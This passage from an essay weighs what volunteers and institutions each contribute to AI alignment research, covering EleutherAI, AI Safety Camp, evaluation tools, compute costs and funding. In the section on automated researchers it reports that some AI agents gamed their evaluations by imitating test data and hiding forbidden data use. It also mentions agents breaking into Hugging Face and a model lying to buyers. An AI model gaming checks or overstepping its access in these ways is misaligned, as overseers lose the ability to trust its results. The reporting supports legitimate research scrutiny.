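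Linsefors answered that the camp deliberately accepted any project that met a minimum standard, so every expert would dislike many of them. She expected experts to disagree about which projects were good, and the low agreement in the *TASTE* study offers some support for this. But Habryka's point about the evidence still holds, because Arb tracked people from editions held between 2020 and 2022, and the camp changed how it chose and ran projects soon afterwards. The $12,000 to $30,000 figure is at best a rough estimate for the camp as it was then.

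Teams' outcomes after the camp are also uneven. By the camp's own count, projects that began there later received about $1.4 million in grants, but roughly two thirds went to two projects. One proposed policies for high-risk AI, and the other, led by Ellen, argues that people cannot keep advanced AI under control. A project on modularity in neural networks got $125,000. The total is therefore some evidence that the camp can start projects, but weaker evidence of how much technical alignment research followed.

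### What survived

EleutherAI continued its research after two of its three founders left. It also kept its public server and its practice of working in the open, and some former members founded their own organizations. But it stopped relying on unpaid members to run nearly everything. Its later record is therefore good evidence that a paid core can sustain a partly volunteer community, but much weaker evidence about what volunteers could have done alone.

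AI Safety Camp kept its programme going after it lost access to most of its money, and it admitted more people than before. This was possible because participants worked unpaid and online, and each team managed its own project. The losses affected paid staff, stipends and support for teams. The organizers could cover a missing salary from their own savings once, but hardly every year.

The camp has not yet shown that it can run without its founders. Linsefors stopped organizing before the 11th edition, but Ellen, who has much of the camp's experience in fundraising and recruiting, remained. The camp also depends heavily on one large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If Ellen left in the same year that the fund stopped giving, Kralisch would have to find money, assess all the proposals and train a successor at once.

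If its grants ended, EleutherAI would face a different difficulty from a three-month camp, which can shrink or skip a year, because an institute has to pay its staff every month. Its volunteers might keep the chat server and some smaller projects going in their spare time, as members did before 2023. Research that needs someone to supervise experiments every weekday would be much harder to continue.

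Both histories also come from organizations that survived and had reasons to write about themselves. Communities that fold seldom publish a retrospective, and their chat servers and websites may disappear too. If 18 of 20 alignment communities folded, someone who read only the survivors' accounts could conclude that volunteer communities usually recover from a crisis.

Failures within a surviving community can also go unrecorded. EleutherAI's retrospective on SOAR lists the four accepted papers by author and title, but doesn't give the topics of the two projects that stopped after a week or explain why they stopped. EleutherAI's 2023 review mentions many smaller communities that members had started around individual projects. Calculating a fair survival rate would require finding out what happened to those communities as well.

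## Alignment work volunteers have carried

EleutherAI and AI Safety Camp have lasted for years, but other researchers mostly depend on what such communities produce: tools that work, results they can build on, and pages that are up to date. The people who made these things were rarely unpaid throughout. Some started as volunteers and later moved to a grant or a contract, and others worked unpaid under a paid manager.

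### Conceptual writing

Conceptual work is the easiest kind of alignment research to start unpaid, because making an argument about AI doesn't require a model or compute. The hobbyist who took up alignment in 2019 started with unpaid conceptual work and later got funding. The diamond problem is also conceptual work, but it came from a non-profit institute.

When unpaid writers get funding, their work no longer counts as volunteer work. This can make volunteers look less productive than they are, since their best ideas may come after the first grant. A community also can't expect its best writers to stay unpaid.

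Many members of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum write posts and criticism for free, but the sites themselves cost money to run. Oliver Habryka asked for that money on the crowdfunding site Manifund.

A forum post can start a line of research. In a 2022 Alignment Forum post, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described a way to separate the concepts inside a model. The next year, Sharkey and four others published a paper that grew out of the post.

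### Experiments on small open-weight models

Each layer of a language model outputs a list of numbers. In Pythia-70M, one of EleutherAI's small models, the list has 512 numbers. Researchers would like each number to stand for one recognizable thing, such as an apostrophe or a legal term, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model has learned more features than it has numbers, so it represents each feature as a pattern across many numbers.

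Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find these patterns. It converts the model's list **x** into a list **c** of feature strengths, then uses **c** to build a copy of the original, **x̂**. Training minimizes

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁

The first term penalizes a poor copy. The second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes the network to represent each list with only a few active features, and α sets the strength of that push.

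One of the resulting features was active only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next. To score features in bulk, the researchers had GPT-4 describe each one from examples, then had another model use the description to predict where the feature would be active. The features scored better than those from older methods in the early layers, but the advantage nearly disappeared by the last layer. The copies also left out a good deal of information, since the model predicted text noticeably worse when it had to work from them.

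A training run took under an hour on one graphics processor, though a more powerful one than most people own. The three lead authors gave personal email addresses, but the work had some funding. Logan Riggs had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Robert Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy. Hoagy Cunningham credited help from the MATS fellowship. CoreWeave provided EleutherAI with compute for the project, and OpenAI gave credits for its models.

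AI companies also took up the method, though they might have done so without this paper, since Anthropic published a similar result the following month. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team was working to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models. The next year Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team tested whether the autoencoders' features helped to detect harmful requests unlike those in the training data. Much simpler linear probes did better, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a wider shift in the team's work, from reverse-engineering whole models to developing methods it could test against concrete safety goals.

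Other researchers continued to work on the method. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) builds on it and cites Cunningham and colleagues first. The 2023 paper counts as serious research in the sense that others have checked it and built on it, even though some of the checks went against the method.

The paper's original code is in a repository under Cunningham's own name. Cunningham later worked on interpretability at Anthropic and co-authored two 2025 papers that *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites. The paper remains useful without a maintainer, partly because newer libraries, such as Joseph Bloom's SAELens, support the same kind of work.

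### Shared software and benchmarks

EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness still attracts many outside contributors. The notes for its May 2026 release (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*) list 59 changes and 26 first-time contributors. One newcomer made 13 of the changes, and Baber Abbasi, the maintainer who prepared the release, made 10.

Several of the changes corrected scores. One test had been leaving out the body of its questions, another had been corrupting answers that contained brackets, and a function meant to find the median had been returning an arbitrary value. Earlier checks had missed these faults, so researchers who used the affected tests may have published wrong numbers. Many groups rely on the same tool, so a mistake in it, or a volunteer's correction, can affect many papers.

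The notes don't record who was paid. Some contributors' usernames suggest they work for IBM or AMD, and other changes let the harness run on hardware or software from Intel and NVIDIA. A chip company benefits when researchers can test models on its chips, so some of these people probably made their changes as part of their jobs.

According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), hundreds of papers have used the harness, and dozens of organizations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, use it internally. Most of its tests measure general abilities such as mathematics and reading. Alignment researchers are only one group of users, and they benefit from maintenance that others do for their own reasons.

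TransformerLens, a library created by Neel Nanda, is more closely connected to alignment research. It lets researchers record or change the numbers inside a model while the model runs. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over as primary maintainer in April 2024 after Bloom asked him to. Meyer said in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he was doing the job part-time. Jonah Larson, who had worked with Meyer on other projects, took over in February 2026 when Meyer needed to step back. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) doesn't say whether the role is paid.

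The library has thus changed hands at least twice and has kept releasing new versions. Both successors came through personal contacts, and Larson had contributed for several months before taking over, as many successors in other open-source projects had. TransformerLens' *Gallery* lists published research that used the library, some of it by Nanda.

Version 3.0 also made it easier for outsiders to help. Earlier versions rebuilt every type of model inside the library, which took so much work that support for new models lagged. The new version keeps the original model and connects it to the library through an adapter. Automated tests compare the adapter's output with the original model's. A contributor can therefore add one type of model without rebuilding it, and the maintainer has less to check by hand.

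Inspect Evals relied more directly on organized volunteers. It is a collection of tests written for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week groups in which one project manager supervised 5 to 10 volunteer engineers. The volunteers turned published tests into code that anyone could run, and worked in pairs to check each other's versions. UK AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers.

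By autumn 2025 the collection's users included UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, the evaluation group METR and the research institute RAND, according to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*. CAISI based its version of a hacking test on the one in the collection. Arcadia Impact, which ran the project at the time, paid some contributors. Matt Fisher joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and six months later became the project's main senior engineer, working on contract. Jay Bailey, the technical lead, said in a forum comment that the developers worked remotely as contractors.

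As more people contributed, there was more work to review, and Arcadia Impact expected to have only about two thirds of the engineering hours it needed to respond to most contributors on time. It had asked UK AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff but received funding for only 1.2, so it appealed for another $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who gave $10,000 from a budget for such grants, thought a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions.

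On 8 May 2026, when it had more than 120 tests, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new ones from outside contributors. Its *About the Register* explains that thorough checks on every submission created too much friction. Authors now keep their tests in their own repositories and ask Inspect Evals to list them. This makes tests easier to share, but users get less assurance of their quality, and authors may stop maintaining them.

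At that point, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still welcomed corrections to existing tests. By 23 November, when the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) came out, only people with prior approval could submit code. Everyone else could report problems and upload records showing them. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the collection. Volunteers helped it grow quickly, but its upkeep has come to depend on a small, mostly paid group.

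Inspect, the software that runs these tests, has also had contributors without secure funding. In *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a developer asked for another $10,000 to cover the next month while looking for long-term funding. Another organization, Meridian Labs, had already based two of its packages on the developer's code.

### Replication of published results

Volunteers who add a published test to Inspect Evals also do a limited form of replication. They run frontier models on their version and compare the scores with the published ones. Abbas and colleagues ask for a match within 5% and investigate larger differences, which are fairly common because the original papers often leave out details such as model settings.

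To save money, contributors often run only a random part of a test, spending at most $100 or covering 10% to 20% of the questions. This makes the comparison with the published score less reliable. Suppose the published score is 60% and the rule allows a difference of five percentage points. On 100 randomly chosen questions, a volunteer's perfect version of the test would still fail about a quarter of the time. A version with a bug that lowered the true score to 50% would pass almost one time in five. With 500 questions, both kinds of mistake would happen about 2% of the time or less.

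Matching the original score shows only that the new code works like the old code. Testing a finding usually takes a new experiment, such as the comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes by a salaried team at Google DeepMind. The team also published replications and negative results that didn't meet its standard for a paper. Volunteers could do similar work on small models, though it brings little recognition.

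### Explanations and directories

AISafety.info, also called Stampy, answers questions about AI safety for newcomers. A volunteer team around Rob Miles, who makes videos on the subject, created it. According to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, volunteer developers built the site, and a planned redesign would come sooner if another volunteer offered to lead it.

The project later tried paying writers. It offered up to five fellows $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing, or up to $37,500 in total. Volunteers could still contribute, and the organizers said this would help them if they applied for a later fellowship.

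By May 2026, Stampy's AI Safety Info was short of money. *Keep Stampy Alive*, its funding appeal, said the site was "about to die" and had raised $395 of the $40,000 it wanted. A skeleton crew was spending $6,000 a month, half the usual amount. Existing articles can be kept online cheaply, but explanations of what AI can do soon become misleading if nobody revises them.

AISafety.com lists courses, jobs, funders, events and other resources. It relied on volunteers in its early days, and Søren Elverlin, who owned the project, paid costs himself. According to the site's *About us* page, it now gets about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is also AI Safety Camp's main funder. The money pays for one full-time employee, one part-time employee, and costs such as hosting. More than 30 other people volunteer, usually for one project at a time.

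Paid staff can do the routine work that has to continue between volunteer projects. *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes* reports that lists of courses, funders and local groups generally become outdated, so AISafety.com had scheduled regular checks of every entry. Volunteers do more of the work that can be done in a short time. For example, AISafety.com planned a four-day hackathon in Blackpool in September 2026 to improve the site, with free accommodation and meals.

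AISafety.com also publishes a list of *Volunteer projects*. The version of 24 March 2026 had 34 entries, of which 17 were active, 14 were seeking an owner and three were paused. At least two of the active projects, a dataset of alignment writing and a chatbot, also needed new maintainers. Ten of the 14 projects seeking an owner listed Robertson or the Center for Existential Safety as the contact. Many of the 14 may therefore be ideas from a few people rather than projects whose leaders left.

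Almost none of the projects do research. The closest is AI-Plans, which collects plans for solving alignment and asks volunteers to criticize them. Most others are directories, websites, campaigns or ways for people to meet, and two of the active ones are separate feeds of AI safety news and articles. The list is for projects that support the field, so it is weak evidence of how many volunteers do research elsewhere. But it suggests that people propose support projects faster than others offer to run them.

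### What makes the work suitable for volunteers

Volunteers' ability to do a kind of work depends on whether they can divide it, check it with little effort, do it on ordinary equipment, delay it without harm, and do it in public. Benkler's theory accounts for the first three conditions. The work has to tolerate delay because volunteers have jobs and families, and it has to be work they can do in public because an open community can't control who reads its plans.

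| Kind of work | Can people divide it? | Can they check it cheaply? | Is ordinary equipment enough? | Can it wait? | Can they do it in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual writing | With difficulty | No | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Experiments on small open-weight models | Partly | The numbers, but not always their meaning | Often, with some rented compute | Usually | Usually |
| Shared software and benchmarks | Yes | Partly, with automated tests | Mostly | New features can, urgent repairs can't | Mostly, except for secret test questions |
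| Replication | Often | Scores, but not always conclusions | Depends on the model | Usually | Usually |
| Explanations and directories | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Articles can wait longer than job listings | Yes |

These are rough judgments, and projects within a category differ. Conceptual writing is hard to divide and check, but volunteers can start it because it needs little equipment and has no fixed deadline. A writer can leave an argument unfinished for six months without disrupting anyone else's experiment.

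Work on shared software is easier to divide, but its users may need fixes quickly. Major users of Inspect Evals sometimes made urgent requests that needed attention within about 24 hours. A volunteer may be able to answer one on a particular day, but few can promise to be available every weekday. The need for reliable availability is a strong reason to have a paid core team, even when unpaid contributors can write most of the code.

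Openness can also spoil a benchmark. If its questions and answers are online, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model may score well because it has memorized them. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way for outsiders to use private questions without risking a leak. An open community can help design a private benchmark, but it would have to restrict access to the final version.

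### Automated researchers

AI agents are now good at small experiments that produce a score, a kind of work volunteers can also do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, revealing private information and following instructions hidden in a document.

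For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the results so far, chose a training method and wrote a short description of it. A monitoring model checked the agent's code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their scores and code, so each could improve on what the others had tried.

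Three to five tests measured each failure. On each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed:

(new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would get zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 60%. The agents therefore had to find methods that improved results on every test.

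The agents made progress on all ten failures. The top methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on larger models in later checks. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it.

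The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's other abilities scored above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so an idea gets zero if it fails to improve results on just one test. A second attempt might have fixed that.

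Choosing the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of three percentage points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the top methods also outperformed the untrained models on the unseen tests for all ten failures.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the ideas of six researchers. But it also reports that the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal, so one of the six had a much better idea than the average suggests.

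Each AI agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. Eight hours of work by one human researcher, at $150 an hour, cost $1,200. The agents' total excludes the processors used for training and the other AI systems that reviewed the literature and checked for cheating, so a volunteer would have to pay more.

Such agents could let volunteers do more research. Someone with four free hours a week could spend them choosing questions and examining results while agents ran experiments overnight. Running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130 in model fees, which some hobbyists could afford occasionally. Anthropic released the software that coordinates the agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also released the code for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which agents beat human researchers on a different alignment problem.

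Agents could also reduce maintainers' workload. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft TransformerLens adapters for contributors to complete. Inspect Evals encourages people to use coding agents but requires a human to review and test the code before submission.

Volunteers could also make the tests that agents need. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. They found that gains from improving a model on only one test did not generalize, so agents need several tests that approach the same failure differently. A nurse might write questions about drug doses to see whether a model admits when it is unsure, and a lawyer might do the same for court deadlines. This work is easy to divide and draws on knowledge that a small AI safety team may not have.

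But agents could also replace volunteers. A company can start agent searches on ten failures at once, while a volunteer who works on Sundays may need two months to test one idea for reducing sycophancy. Human ideas also did not improve performance when Chen and colleagues compared 30 searches that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

Agents may also make outside code less valuable to a project. If a maintainer can get a draft fix from an agent in minutes, reviewing a stranger's version may take more time than it saves. A clear bug report would still be useful. Inspect Evals now asks most outsiders for such reports instead of code, though that decision may have had nothing to do with AI.

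AI agents seem most likely to replace people where tests already exist and an agent can try many methods against them. People still have more to contribute in deciding what a test should measure or whether an improvement is real. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that automated researchers will do a huge amount of experimental work, but also discusses how hard their work may be to evaluate.

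The agents' work needs checking because some of them cheated. The monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, a rate that would produce about four cases in a search with 150 attempts. Some agents built training data that imitated the tests, and others hid their use of forbidden data. A volunteer with neither a good monitor nor enough experience to notice the cheating could publish such a result as a genuine improvement.

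People usually gain that experience by running experiments. If agents do all the simple ones, newcomers may lose a way to learn and to earn the trust that leads to a grant or a contract. A community could still give beginners experiments that an agent would finish overnight, then let them compare their results with the agent's. This would take mentors' time and add little new research at first, but some beginners might later be able to tell when an agent had cheated.

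## Alignment work that needs institutions

A hobbyist can afford to run a few AI agents overnight on a small model, but the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Volunteers also face obstacles other than money. Some alignment work requires using a model that isn't public, keeping a secret for decades, or having someone on duty every weekday.

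### What compute costs

At $2,400 a day, using AI costs $50,400 for a month of 21 working days and $600,000 for a year of 250. OpenAI probably spends less, because these figures are based on the list prices it charges outside customers, but a volunteer would have to pay those prices. Processors for training models would cost extra.

It may also go out of date quickly. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to researchers' use of coding agents, also valued at the prices customers pay. Growth that fast can't last long, but just two more months of it would quadruple the bill.

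The tenth AI Safety Camp supported 32 projects. Ellen reported that it cost $189,000, including $110,000 in salaries for three organizers and $76,000 in stipends for research leads and people on low incomes. The total would have paid for one OpenAI researcher's use of AI for 79 working days.

Specialist organizations have far more money. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Resolution, a new organization for alignment research, describes a much larger budget in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It can count on $108 million of the grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs.

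| Budget | Amount | Working days of AI use at $2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|
| One MATS fellow's compute for a month | $8,000 | 3 |
| AI Safety Camp's tenth edition | $189,000 | 79 |
| METR's spending in 2024 | $8.2 million | about 3,400 |
| Resolution's grant | $160 million | about 67,000 |

Many useful experiments cost much less than a month of an OpenAI researcher's AI use. The cost depends largely on whether the answer might change with the size of the model. Suppose a group wants to know whether a safeguard survives retraining. It tries ten kinds of attack with five amounts of data and runs each combination three times, for a total of 150 runs. On a small model, each run takes one processor an hour, so if a rented processor costs $3 an hour, the experiment costs $450. On a large model, each run might take eight processors ten hours, and the experiment would cost $36,000. Volunteers can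 pay for the small version themselves, but readers will want to know whether the safeguard also works on the models people actually use.

Conceptual research has been cheap because it needed only people's time, but this may be changing. Resolution argues that the best AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and it plans to pay for large amounts of AI reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs. If this approach works, a volunteer working on the diamond problem in their spare time may be competing with a team that can have AI try hundreds of arguments in a night.

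### Borrowed and pooled compute

Companies sometimes give compute away, as EleutherAI's early donors did. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. At similar prices, a full grant would cover the $36,000 version of the safeguard experiment. The credits are for Tinker, the company's service for retraining models, so the company controls who gets them and which models recipients can study with them.

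Shared facilities offer more than credits, but they usually have entry requirements. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, provides grants, office space and compute at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Its call for proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, warns that the AI industry risks centralizing compute, talent and decision-making, and presents the hubs as a decentralized alternative. But the institute chooses the projects and gives priority to people who want to be active, in-person members. The hubs would have been little use to rmoehn, the programmer in southern Japan who did not want to move to a research hub.

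Researchers can use some facilities remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which researchers at Northeastern University built with money from the US National Science Foundation, hosts large open-weight models. Outsiders can read and change the models' internal values without owning the hardware. The facility's staff decide which models to host, and its future depends on public research budgets.

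Volunteers could also pool their own machines, although slow connections make it hard to train a single model this way. In ordinary training, processors work on different examples and exchange updates after every step, which takes a fraction of a second inside a data center. A full update for a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 16 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take an hour and 47 minutes to send it. Newer methods reduce the problem by letting each machine train alone for many steps before sending a compressed update.

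In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used outside contributors' computers to help train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The contributors' computers generated practice answers, which requires little communication between machines. Prime Intellect decided what to train and updated the model on machines it controlled.

Many alignment experiments are easier to divide among volunteers because they don't require one long training run. The 150 runs in the safeguard example are independent, so 150 volunteers could each do one on the small model. The organizer would have to repeat some runs to catch faulty or invented results. The large version would still need donated machines, since few people own eight data-center processors.

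### Access to models and records

Anyone can pay to use a released frontier model, so a volunteer could easily repeat the car-dealer experiment on one. Finding out why the model lied to buyers is harder. A researcher might need to see the numbers inside the model, compare it with a version from before its safety training, or search the training records for examples that rewarded lying. Companies keep the models' internals, earlier versions, and training records private because competitors could copy them, and because nobody can recall a leaked model.

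Testing a model before release requires the company's cooperation, even if the test is only a simple conversation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has such cooperation. According to its *The Alignment Project*, the institute has priority access to top models and has recruited over 100 technical staff. It has also expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a research memorandum of understanding. Such memoranda are usually not legally binding, so a company that signs one may be free to share less later.

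A company can trust an institute more easily than an open community, partly because the institute has a legal identity, secure offices and staff it can dismiss. A volunteer can sign a confidentiality agreement too, but the company has to vet them first. If vetting costs the same for everyone, a volunteer who works four hours a week costs ten times as much to vet per hour of testing as someone who works 40.

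Researchers can study open-weight models without the developer's permission, and these models are getting closer to the frontier. UK AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber capabilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Developers still decide whether to release the weights of their next model, but they can't take back copies already downloaded.

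Volunteers can therefore study the internals of models nearly as capable as the best closed ones. This is enough to answer many general questions, such as whether a certain kind of training makes models more likely to lie. It can't show whether a particular unreleased model lies, because two models with similar hacking skills may have had very different training. The credits for closed models that The Alignment Project offers its grantees don't solve this either, because they pay for more conversations but don't reveal what happens inside the model.

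Investigating an incident requires even more access, because much of the evidence is in the company's own logs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organizations. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). A volunteer could have analyzed whatever the companies published, but could not have discovered what they left out.

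### Findings that have to stay secret

Volunteers who test models may find something the public should not see. Suppose a member of an open chat server gets a model to correct a mistake in a recipe for a dangerous virus, then posts the correction to ask whether it is right. Strangers may copy the post before anyone deletes it. EleutherAI's open server helps newcomers join, but it would be a bad place to discuss such findings.

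Volunteers on open-source security teams often receive reports of flaws in private and keep them secret until a fix is ready. These secrets are short-lived, because publishing a flaw does much less harm once users have installed the fix. A secret about a virus may have to last for decades, and a volunteer community's membership changes too fast for that. If a community started with 120 members, gained 60 a year and told every member the secret, 720 people would know it after ten years.

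The community could share a dangerous finding with only three or four trusted members, but they would still need a safe place to store it and an expert to check it. Governments are better placed to provide both. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity lab. A volunteer who finds something dangerous can report it privately to specialists, as long as the volunteer knows whom to contact and someone replies.

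### Work that can't wait, and results that decide a release

A company that lets outsiders test a model before release will usually want results soon. Suppose an evaluator has ten working days to run tests for deception that take 300 hours of work. Four full-time employees could finish in time. Volunteers with four free hours a week would each contribute eight hours, so the evaluator would need 38 of them, and the company would have to let them all use the model. The evaluator would then have to repeat the tests in the same way on the next model to find out whether deception had become more common.

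An investigation into what AI agents did inside another company's systems could take weeks of full-time reading. Volunteers could help for a day or two, but a paid team would have to stay with it until the end. People do sometimes accept demanding duties without pay, such as the volunteers who make up most of Britain's lifeboat crews and go out at night and in storms. But a charity with paid staff trains them and keeps the boats ready, and they can usually return to their jobs the next day.

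When a company uses a test result to decide whether to release a model, someone also has to be accountable for that result. Suppose a company will release a sales assistant only if it lies to fewer than 5% of buyers. An evaluator runs 100 conversations and finds three lies. Even if the true rate were 6%, a sample of 100 would contain three or fewer lies about one time in seven. Someone has to decide whether to delay the release and run another thousand conversations. If buyers later complain, the same person or organization should have to explain that decision.

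The Busy Beaver community could accept a proof from a pseudonymous contributor because a proof assistant checked every step. People outside an AI company can't rerun a test on its unreleased model, so they have to trust the evaluator's account. They have more reason to trust that account if the evaluator publishes its methods and would lose work or funding over a careless mistake. UK AISI is part of a government department, so members of Parliament can question the responsible minister about its work.

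Volunteers can add to this accountability after a release by running the same conversations on the public model. These checks would come too late to stop a bad release, but evaluators who expect them have a reason to be careful. In this example, a volunteer would need the exact instructions and the evaluator's definition of a lie. The evaluator could publish both without revealing anything about the model.

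### Grants for outsiders

UK AISI launched The Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research worldwide. In its first round, the project awarded £27 million to 60 projects, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million and averaging £450,000. Grantees could also get advice from UK AISI's alignment researchers. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported at the launch that support would include up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

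UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. At most 7.5% of applications succeeded.

UK AISI's announcement describes three of the grantees:

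- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language, which should make their reasoning easier for people to follow.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget.
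- Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model will result.

None of the three is a volunteer project. The Yale and MIT economists are outsiders to the AI companies, but they have salaries and colleagues. UK AISI's criteria for every application included feasibility and the team's capability, both of which an unpaid researcher working alone would struggle to show. Even the smallest grant could probably pay one person for a year, so a volunteer who won it would no longer need to work unpaid during that time. The fund is therefore better at bringing established academics into alignment than at supporting communities of volunteers.

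OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company says its money doesn't influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that reviewers have already vetted. This is a real safeguard, because UK AISI and its reviewers chose the grantees and OpenAI could not.

OpenAI also argues that AI companies are uniquely placed to do research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute, and that independent teams should test other assumptions and explore theory. This division of labor matches what most outsiders can afford. But if everyone accepted it, the companies would do nearly all the research on their own unreleased models, and outsiders would have little chance to find problems the companies had missed or played down.

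### The case against institutions

Institutions have the money and access that volunteers lack, but often get them from the companies they study. For example, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services support The Alignment Project, and OpenAI chose the organizations that investigated its agents. An evaluator that wants early access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. Unpaid researchers who work on open-weight models don't have this incentive because they don't depend on such access.

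Money from philanthropists can depend on AI companies too. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of these companies is becoming tied to their valuations. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, and Anthropic has since done so. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

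Much of this money could disappear if AI companies' share prices fell. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked people familiar with the field how likely the leading companies were to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent said that Claude estimated 10% and that their own guess would have been higher, if anything. A philanthropist with three quarters of a $1 billion fortune in AI shares would lose $600 million if those shares fell by 80%.

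Another of Chen's respondents suggested that this might not matter much, since grants might be worth less if AI had slowed down. That is plausible for research on future systems, but people would still use the models companies had already released, and someone would have to keep testing them.

A crash would also hurt volunteer organizations. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, have much of their wealth tied to AI. AI Safety Camp, AISafety.com and Resolution could therefore all lose funding at the same time. Volunteers' time would be less affected, since few of them live on AI shares, but they might have nobody to organize their projects.

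Large grants can also narrow the range of research. The whole first round of The Alignment Project came to about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research was about as large, and its grant to Resolution was more than four times as large. In 2024 the same funder spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The field now has far more money, but one funder's view of what is promising affects a large share of it.

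Big organizations also attract researchers from smaller ones. Several members of UK AISI's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, another alignment group, have joined Resolution, which has a large office in Berkeley. They may well achieve more together, and Resolution's founders argue that a critical mass of people with plenty of compute can keep up with AI companies better than scattered academics can. The founders also plan to pass some of the grant to researchers elsewhere. But concentrating researchers in one organization leaves fewer outsiders to notice mistaken assumptions its staff share.

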